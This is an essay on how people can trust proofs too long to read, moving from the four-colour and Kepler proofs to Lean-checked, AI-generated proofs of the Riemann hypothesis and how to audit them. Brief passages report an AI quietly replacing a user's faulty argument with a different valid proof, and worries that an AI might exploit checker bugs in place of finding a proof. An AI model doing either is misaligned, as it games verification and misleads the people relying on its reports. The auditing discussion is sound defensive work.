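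Fregnan's code review experiment, whose participants were mostly software developers, showed that expertise has limits too. The accuracy figures for laypeople may be too high, because Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the people they recruited, nearly all for failing practice questions.

The small size of the explanations is a more serious problem. We can't infer how people would cope with thousands of rules from how they coped with ten. The participants also dealt with one case at a time, which is much easier than auditing a whole model. At small sizes, a longer explanation may even be better. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and others in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how a recommendation system worked.

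The alien experiments also had no strict time limit, and the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. That is probably why complicated explanations mostly made people slower rather than less accurate. Lage and colleagues expect that people would make more mistakes if their time were limited, as it would be for an auditor who has a deadline and a very long explanation to check.

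## What did mathematicians conclude about proofs too long to read?

Unlike most of the people in those experiments, mathematicians are trained to check arguments and have strong reasons to get them right. Since 1976 they have had to decide whether to believe proofs that none of them can read.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that he needed only four colours to keep neighbouring counties different. The four-colour theorem states that four are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, with help from John Koch and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

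They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed small arrangements of countries, called configurations, and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. But none of them can appear in it. Removing the configuration would leave a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours, and that colouring can always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist, so no map needs five colours.

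People did the first step by hand, showing that the list is unavoidable. Wilson recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that this took 487 rules and an examination of about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. The computer did the second step for each of the 1,482 configurations listed in the published version. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

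Appel's daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages of handwork and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to fix. Haken was encouraged by how easy the repairs were. If a configuration turned out not to work, the team could usually replace it with others, so a single error was unlikely to ruin the proof.

Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the result at Berkeley, people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while people under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations (quoted in Secco and Pereira, 2017, *Proofs Versus Experiments*).

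The younger group had a point. More than twenty years later, Thomas wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the handwork. The most thorough attempt, a master's thesis, had covered about 40% of one of the handwork's two parts. Thomas and three colleagues had also tried, but soon gave up and spent a year finding their own proof, which used 633 configurations and 32 rules.

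They used a computer for both steps, and wrote out the first as about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person can read and check each line, but Thomas admitted that checking them all would take "an amount of persistence and determination my coauthors and I do not possess". At SmartBear's rate of 500 lines an hour, 13,000 lines would take only 26 hours, so a line of formal proof can evidently take much longer to check than a line of ordinary code.

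### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is. His argument turns on whether a proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can take it in and check it. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians have traditionally expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable (possible to write out in formal logic).
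2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. People trust those calculations because of evidence about how computers behave, much as a scientist trusts an instrument.
4. Mathematicians therefore know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment, and it is the first theorem they have known in this way.

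The second premise is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes used "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. They borrow a distinction from a 2006 paper by the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, in which a proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. They conclude that the four-colour proof is globally surveyable but partly fails the local test. Anyone who has followed the outline above knows what the computer had to establish and why that would prove the theorem, even though nobody can repeat the calculations by hand. The programmer who copied the line with the counter had the opposite difficulty, since the line was easy to follow but its role in the program was not.

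Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof doesn't become a different kind of proof because I can't follow it, and the same should go for the proof of a computer that uses methods mathematicians already accept. This seems right about the word "proof", but it leaves open how anyone can know that the computer's proof is correct.

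Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that relying on empirical beliefs in a proof was nothing new. A person who does a long sum on paper relies on the belief that they made no slip. Long proofs by people raise the same doubt on a larger scale. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up about 10,000 pages by many authors. According to a commenter on Richard Lipton's blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), one case in it depended on an unpublished manuscript from the early 1980s. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap about twenty years later. The commenter thought it inconceivable that the whole classification was free of errors, but was still sure that no group was missing, because specialists had thoroughly investigated where another might be found.

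A more practical reply is that finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. It doesn't matter how somebody solved a sudoku, since anyone can check the finished grid. Similarly, a huge and unreliable program can search for a proof, provided it writes down every step for a small, separate program to check. People then have to trust only the small program and the computer that runs it.

Tymoczko's third premise is true, but it is also true of most modern mathematics. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Mathematicians also did not start accepting experiments in place of proofs. Paulson's example, given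 three years before Alpöge's proof, was the Riemann hypothesis. Extensive calculations suggested that it was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof.

### Proofs that nobody wants to retell

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had a different complaint about unreadable proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that writing a proof is only the first step towards making people believe a theorem. (Richard Lipton is not the Lipton who wrote about simulatability.) The mathematician explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting, writes it up for referees. Later readers put it in their own words, generalise it and use the result in other proofs. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found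 the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues thought people could never come to trust program verification (proving that a program meets its specification) in this way. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED". The proof would be too long, shallow and dull for anyone to sketch on a napkin for a friend. Nobody would build on it either, because real programs keep changing and a proof about one version may not hold for the next. They considered a verification worthless unless people could read and understand it.

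They were right that people would not read verifications, but one of their own examples is evidence against their conclusion. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results, each based on complicated calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and each badly wanted to find the other's mistake, but neither could. A third group then produced another proof, which supported the Americans. Expert readers had failed to find the error in a long calculation, and computers are good at checking such calculations.

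Logicians can have good reason to trust a small automatic proof checker, because they can read it, try it on thousands of other proofs and compare it with rival checkers they write. De Millo and colleagues considered automatic checking but thought that trusting a checker would be blind faith. Logicians can apply the social process De Millo and colleagues described to the checker itself, which benefits every proof it checks. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that published their paper answered them. According to a comment on that letter, they made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification, which seems fair.

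One of those observations is still true. Someone has to turn what people want from a program into a formal specification, and no proof can show that they did it correctly. The next section covers the same problem for theorems.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised an objection that would apply even if verifications were short and enjoyable to read. He argued that a proof can establish something about a program as text, but what happens when a physical machine runs the program is an empirical matter, because the machine may not behave as the proof assumes.

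By 2009 researchers had produced machine-checked correctness proofs for a working C compiler, CompCert, and for the core of an operating system, seL4. These proofs showed that useful software could be verified, though Fetzer was right that verification does not cover faults in the chips. Such faults matter less for mathematics than for an aircraft, whose computer has to work on every flight. A proof checker has to give the right answer only once, and anyone who doubts the answer can repeat the run on another machine. Thomas judged the chance of the same hardware or compiler error on every system to be infinitesimal compared with the chance that a person would make a mistake checking as many cases.

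### Machine-checked proofs of old theorems

Rerunning a program does not help if the program itself is wrong. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, made this criticism of both computer proofs of the four-colour theorem, because programmers' mistakes are the most common kind of computer error. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had already proposed using the computer more, to check a proof that the program is right whenever it outputs "yes". The theorem would then follow from that proof and one run of the program.

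Gonthier began in 2000 by proving that part of Thomas and his colleagues' code was correct. He then had to ask whether he had defined "correct" properly, and decided he could only be sure by formalising the entire theorem. He finished in 2005 with a proof of about 60,000 lines, which the proof assistant Coq checked.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture went through a similar process under more pressure. The conjecture, from the early 1600s, states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the original proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

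The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a dozen referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. In 2004 the mathematician Robert MacPherson told a Royal Society meeting that the referees had handled the theory as they would in any other paper, but that every attempt by people to check the computer parts had failed. Richard Lipton, who was there, recalls that the attendees could not agree on whether such an argument was a proof.

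By then, Hales had started a project to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take 20 years of one person's work. A large team finished it in 2014, at about 500,000 lines. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that an ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours. The statement assumes three claims that need heavy computation, which the team verified separately. The formal proof was no easier to read than the original, but it removed the referees' remaining doubt because a computer could check it without anyone having to read it.

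### Proofs by exhaustive search

Some proofs are long because a computer has ruled out an enormous number of cases. One concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. You can keep a running total of every term in such a sequence, or of every second term, every third, and so on. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that in any infinite sequence of this kind, some such total gets as far from zero as you like.

A person can show in a few lines that no sequence of 12 terms keeps all these totals within 1 of zero. In each running total, the first two terms must cancel, as must the third and fourth, and so on. Suppose the first term is +1 (if it is −1, the same argument works with every sign reversed). Then the 2nd is −1, the 4th is +1 because it cancels the 2nd, and the 3rd is −1 because it cancels the 4th. By the same rule, the 6th is +1, the 5th −1, the 10th +1, the 9th −1 and the 12th −1. The 3rd, 6th,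 9th and 12th terms then add up to −2.

Nobody has found a comparable argument when the totals may go as far as 2. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, translated this case into a formula of true-or-false statements and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. They obtained a sequence of 1,160 terms and a 13-gigabyte proof that 1,161 is impossible. At one character per byte and the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assumed, reading the proof nonstop would take about 23 years.

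Two years later Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²). This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to split the numbers up to 7,825, a figure with 2,356 digits, so the solver had to rule out huge numbers of splits at once. This took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which would take roughly 350,000 years to read.

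Checking that proof took about four years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). The mathematician Ronald Graham, who had offered $100 in the 1980s for a solution, accepted the proof and paid.

### Correct, but why?

By the early 2020s mathematicians had good reason to think that people can know a proof is correct without reading it, but they had not settled whether such a proof explains anything. Ian Stewart had complained that the four-colour proof makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", since it gives no reason why a suitable list of configurations should exist. His complaint is about more than length, because someone who understands why the steps are sufficient, and so has a global survey of the proof, can still find it a coincidence that every configuration passes the test.

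At the 2004 meeting, most of the leading mathematicians argued against computer-aided proofs on similar grounds. Paul Cohen put it most strongly, saying that the purpose of a proof is to give insight, not to check that something is true. Weatherall and Wolfson take a related view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

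Cohen's view seems too narrow, because a theorem can be useful before anyone understands it. Louis Kauffman used the four-colour theorem to prove a fact about multiplying vectors in three-dimensional space, and he needed to know only that the theorem was true.

Formalising a proof can also produce insight. To formalise the four-colour theorem, Gonthier had to spell out every step, and he looked for any simplification that would spare him work. This led him to new mathematics, including what was, as far as he knew, a new definition of what it takes for a map to fit on a flat surface. But he gained this understanding by writing the proof, which a mathematician who receives a finished proof from an AI has not done.

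Sometimes a different proof provides the explanation. In 2015 Terence Tao proved Erdős's conjecture for every bound at once, with an argument that people can read. His argument does not show why the limit in Konev and Lisitsa's case is exactly 1,160 terms, and there may be no short reason for that number. For the four-colour theorem, Cook wrote in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) that everyone accepts the result but that no proof has ever let a reader see why four colours are enough.

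## What must a person still read when a machine has checked the proof?

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can leave checking the proof to a proof assistant, but they still have to read the theorem's statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, this cuts the reading from 17 million lines to about twenty.

Anyone who accepts a theorem on this basis relies on the kernel to reject every invalid step. They also rely on the axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, and on the formal statement, which is the claim and the definitions it depends on. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, but the axioms are quick to check because Lean will list every one that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first treats two claims that imply each other as equal, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent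 objects as a single object, and the third lets them pick a member from any non-empty collection. Sutherland found that these three are the only axioms the Riemann proof depends on.

The kernel and the formal statement need more care. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a guide for people who hear that a theorem must be true because Lean has checked it. It sets out four questions to ask about such code: whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

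### Does the statement match the intended claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version with a deliberate mistake:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement, because writing down a false statement is not an error.

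Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake, since no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes a claim easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed one from Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. The Lean statement required the sum of the two primes minus the target number to equal 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0 instead of −14. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every target, even though they add up only to 6. The proof passed all six kernel checks because the statement is true as written.

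People also unintentionally overstate what their Lean code proves. Artificial Wasteland, a website with pages about machine-checked theorems, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but the site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Buzzard found a similar gap in OpenAI's papers. For around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code for these papers covered their main theorems, but a reader who saw Lean code next to a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

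Alpöge's main theorem uses a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. He therefore could not adjust it to suit the proof. The zeta function turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The statement is that any input where zeta is 0 has a real part of ½, unless the input is 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4 and so on).

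Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it excludes. Without the condition on even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at −2. The condition on 1 is needed only if zeta is assigned the value 0 there. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 there. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. Because the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, but a reader can't tell that from the statement alone, since it depends on how Mathlib defines zeta.

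So there is more to read than the twenty lines. Sutherland's file of the release's five theorem statements and the material they depend on has 51,692 declarations (definitions and theorems), compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Hardly anyone will read all of them. Mathematicians trust them because they belong to a library that many people use and correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts that library, Mathlib, at nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors. If one of its basic definitions were wrong, someone would probably have failed to prove a familiar fact about it. Mathematicians are thus checking definitions through the social process that De Millo and colleagues described for proofs.

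### When the statement itself is long

A theorem about objects not yet in Mathlib needs new definitions, which can be very long. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose formal statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Reading 10,000 lines would take 20 hours at SmartBear's upper limit, and probably much longer for formal mathematics.

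The classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty, and here the proof is finished. The company Axiom directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalise it, and they produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work also revealed a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The machine-checked proof uses a different argument to avoid the problem.

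The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating it requires definitions of all these groups, which take up about 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

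This is good evidence against only some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if the list included a group that doesn't belong, the theorem would still be true. A definition loose enough to cover many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

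An auditor can test a definition as well as read it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves the size of each and that each is simple. Mathematicians have known these sizes for decades, so a definition that gave a different size would be wrong. If someone proved the same facts about Tau Ceti's definitions, an expert could check a few short theorems and rely less on reading the 5,600 lines. Such tests would not catch every error, but they are more practical than hoping a reader will notice one wrong entry in a table of permutations.

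### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it turns the code into a detailed proof and sends it to the kernel for checking. If a step fails, the author gets an error message. This takes seconds for a short file. Buzzard had more trouble when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days. He ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

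Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day Alpöge released it. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical copies of the exported proof. The exported proof is a plain record of every step, which other programs can check without running Alpöge's code. Sutherland published it as a 7.7-gigabyte download, so people can recheck it without compiling anything.

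A result like this holds for a particular version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had changed them.

Even larger projects may leave fewer people able to repeat the check. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions one proof of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of using independent checkers does not scale to projects of that size.

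### Does the code prove that statement?

A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` may not state the Riemann hypothesis, because its author could have changed a definition somewhere in the 175,187 files to make the theorem trivial. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It advises treating an AI-generated proof as malicious if nobody has reviewed it.

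For such proofs the guide recommends a tool named comparator. The auditor first writes a short "challenge" file, which states the theorem using only definitions from a trusted library and leaves the proof blank. The tool then runs one or more kernels on the proof and checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement using only the permitted axioms. The auditor has to read the challenge file but can ignore the names and definitions in the rest of the code.

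Members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis that imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and a second, independent tool, and both tools confirmed that the statements were the same.

Neither tool compares a Lean proof with an argument in a paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* how this gap can mislead. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, so the theorem passed the check even though the user's argument was wrong.

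We should expect this if an AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the original argument. If the original argument has a gap, the AI can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much bigger result, OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. But Lean has not checked the paper's own version of these steps, so referees still need to.

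They also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim concerns the worst case. People can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore the paper, so a mismatch between it and the machine-checked proof doesn't matter to them. But someone who wants to learn the method, or to use one of the paper's estimates in another proof, may be relying on a step that no machine has checked. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no accompanying paper.

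### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that this is false, but the proof was not valid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, so an author could exploit the gap to prove anything.

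Independent kernels are meant to catch this kind of error, but an older version of nanoda, the main such kernel, also accepted the proof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a separate bug let this expression through. Nanoda's bug already had a fix when Lean's was discovered, and Lean's developers wrote theirs within an hour of the report.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson responded that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second kernel, had caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson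 by showing that an independent checker can catch such errors, but these came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a false theorem that people had started to believe.

Bugs elsewhere in Lean can mislead people too, so the check marks in its editor are not enough for a proof that nobody can read. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an error in how Lean split strings of text. Because of the error, a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough for a screenshot, could appear on screen with the check marks of a correct one. The error affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

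AI models caused much of this sudden concern. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean kernel had very few serious bugs for many years, until models became very good at finding them. Some people also worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug than to find a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but thought the only real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false statement.

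Breitner therefore created con-leche, most of which Claude wrote under his supervision. A proof about the checker shows that everything it accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it can't accept a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and hidden flaws in Lean's logic, provided set theory is consistent. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions in the same way.

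This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and a bug in the kernel could in principle hide a flaw in con-leche. But a false theorem would get past both checkers only if its proof exploited both that flaw and a bug in the kernel, which is much less likely than one bug in one program. A person also still has to read the formal statement of what "sound" means for con-leche.

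By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had obtained these results for the Riemann proof:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | No verdict |
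| con-leche's comparison of statements | All five theorems matched |
| comparator, complete run | Still running |

The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron could not handle one type of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted the proof nor found an error in it. Lean4lean, another checker, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, answering yes to all four of Buzzard's questions and listing con-ron among the checkers that had examined it.

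### Trusting the certificate

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that a sceptic does not know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves. Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are also relying on authority, since few of them will ever run a checker or read the statement. But this authority is easier to test than most, because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast enough machine can repeat con-leche's check in minutes. Nobody could easily repeat the referees' work on the Kepler conjecture.

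The certificate is therefore enough for a mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof, as Kauffman used the four-colour theorem, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which ideas made the proof possible or whether they would work on another problem. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, about 17 times Axiom's figure for the original classification of finite simple groups. Another Anthropic employee released a far shorter Lean version five days later.

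On the same day as Alpöge, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within hours, readers using AI models told Vakil they had found problems in it. Mathematicians can follow Masullo's reasoning closely enough to argue about where it fails, but only Alpöge's proof gives them good reason to believe the theorem.

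## Does making an explanation shorter make it easier to understand?

Five days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two far shorter versions that he and his colleagues had produced with Claude. Both are in lsernau's public repository *grh-lean*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) puts the compact edition at about 76,000 lines and the readable edition at about 300,000, so the version the team wrote for people who wanted to read the proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

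### Description length

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a fixed language. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a bakery wants to record on which of the last 1,024 days it was open. A "yes" or "no" for each day takes 1,024 bits. But the bakery closes on Sundays, and stating that rule might take only 40 bits. Suppose it also closed on 24 other days. Picking out one day from 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a list of those days takes 240 bits, plus 10 to say how long the list is. The whole record now takes

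40 + 10 + 240 = 290 bits.

This is a *two-part code*, in which the first part states a rule and the second lists the exceptions. If 20 of the 24 days were public holidays, mentioning public holidays in the rule would make it slightly longer but the total much shorter, because those 20 days would no longer need to be listed.

| Description of the 1,024 days | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
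| Each day separately | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Closed on Sundays | 40 | 250 | 290 |
| Closed on Sundays and public holidays | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| The same, plus a formula that fits the other four days | 160 | 10 | 170 |

The bit counts for the rules are invented. The formula in the last row fits all four days without error, but it uses 100 bits to save 40, which suggests that the fit is accidental and that the formula won't predict the next closure. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the rule with the lowest total number of bits, a method that statisticians call minimum description length.

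Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had independently arrived at a more general measure in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first million digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity because a program of a few lines can compute them. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have high Kolmogorov complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so someone who has shortened a proof usually can't tell how much shorter it could get.

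### Understanding as compression

Chaitin argued that understanding something means compressing it. He pictured a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations. The theory is good if the program is much shorter than the observations, and it explains nothing if the program is just as long.

This fits many cases well. Knowing the bakery's rule lets a customer predict next Sunday, which the list of 1,024 answers alone does not. The 49 sums in the first section (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and so on) prove their claim without compressing it or showing why it holds.

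The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a more careful version in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). On his account, a person understands something if they have a compact mental representation of it and can use that representation to generate the information they need. A student who has memorised Newton's laws has a compact representation, but if they can't use it to work out where a ball will land, they don't understand how the ball moves.

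The Riemann hypothesis shows why Wilkenfeld's second condition matters. Since we know that a Lean proof exists, we can describe one completely with a program that checks every possible Lean file, starting with the shortest, and stops at the first one that proves the hypothesis. Given Lean and its library, this program is barely longer than the statement of the hypothesis. It would eventually print the shortest proof, which therefore has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, however many lines it has. But no real computer could finish the search, and nobody would learn any number theory from reading the program.

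### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's code before Sernau published his versions. The obvious approach was to delete whatever the final theorems don't use. They couldn't do this by simply removing unused files because, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, every file except the main one has at least one other file that imports it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that one project could delete at most about 8% of the code, and that its shortened version never compiled. A second community effort had removed about a fifth of the lines by 26 November, leaving 13.7 million, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026).

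Sernau revealed little about his method, but Jay quotes his description of the main idea. He replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then grouped the result into definitions again. This let him remove repetition across modules (in Lean, each file is a module). Someone who trims one file at a time can't see that another file does nearly the same work. Some parts needed a completely different argument. For example, the new proof removes everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a problem in number theory.

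The last column below again assumes 500 lines an hour and a 40-hour week, which is probably much too fast for formal mathematics.

| Edition | Files | Lines | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | 17 million | 17 years |
| Readable | 801 | 300,000 | 15 weeks |
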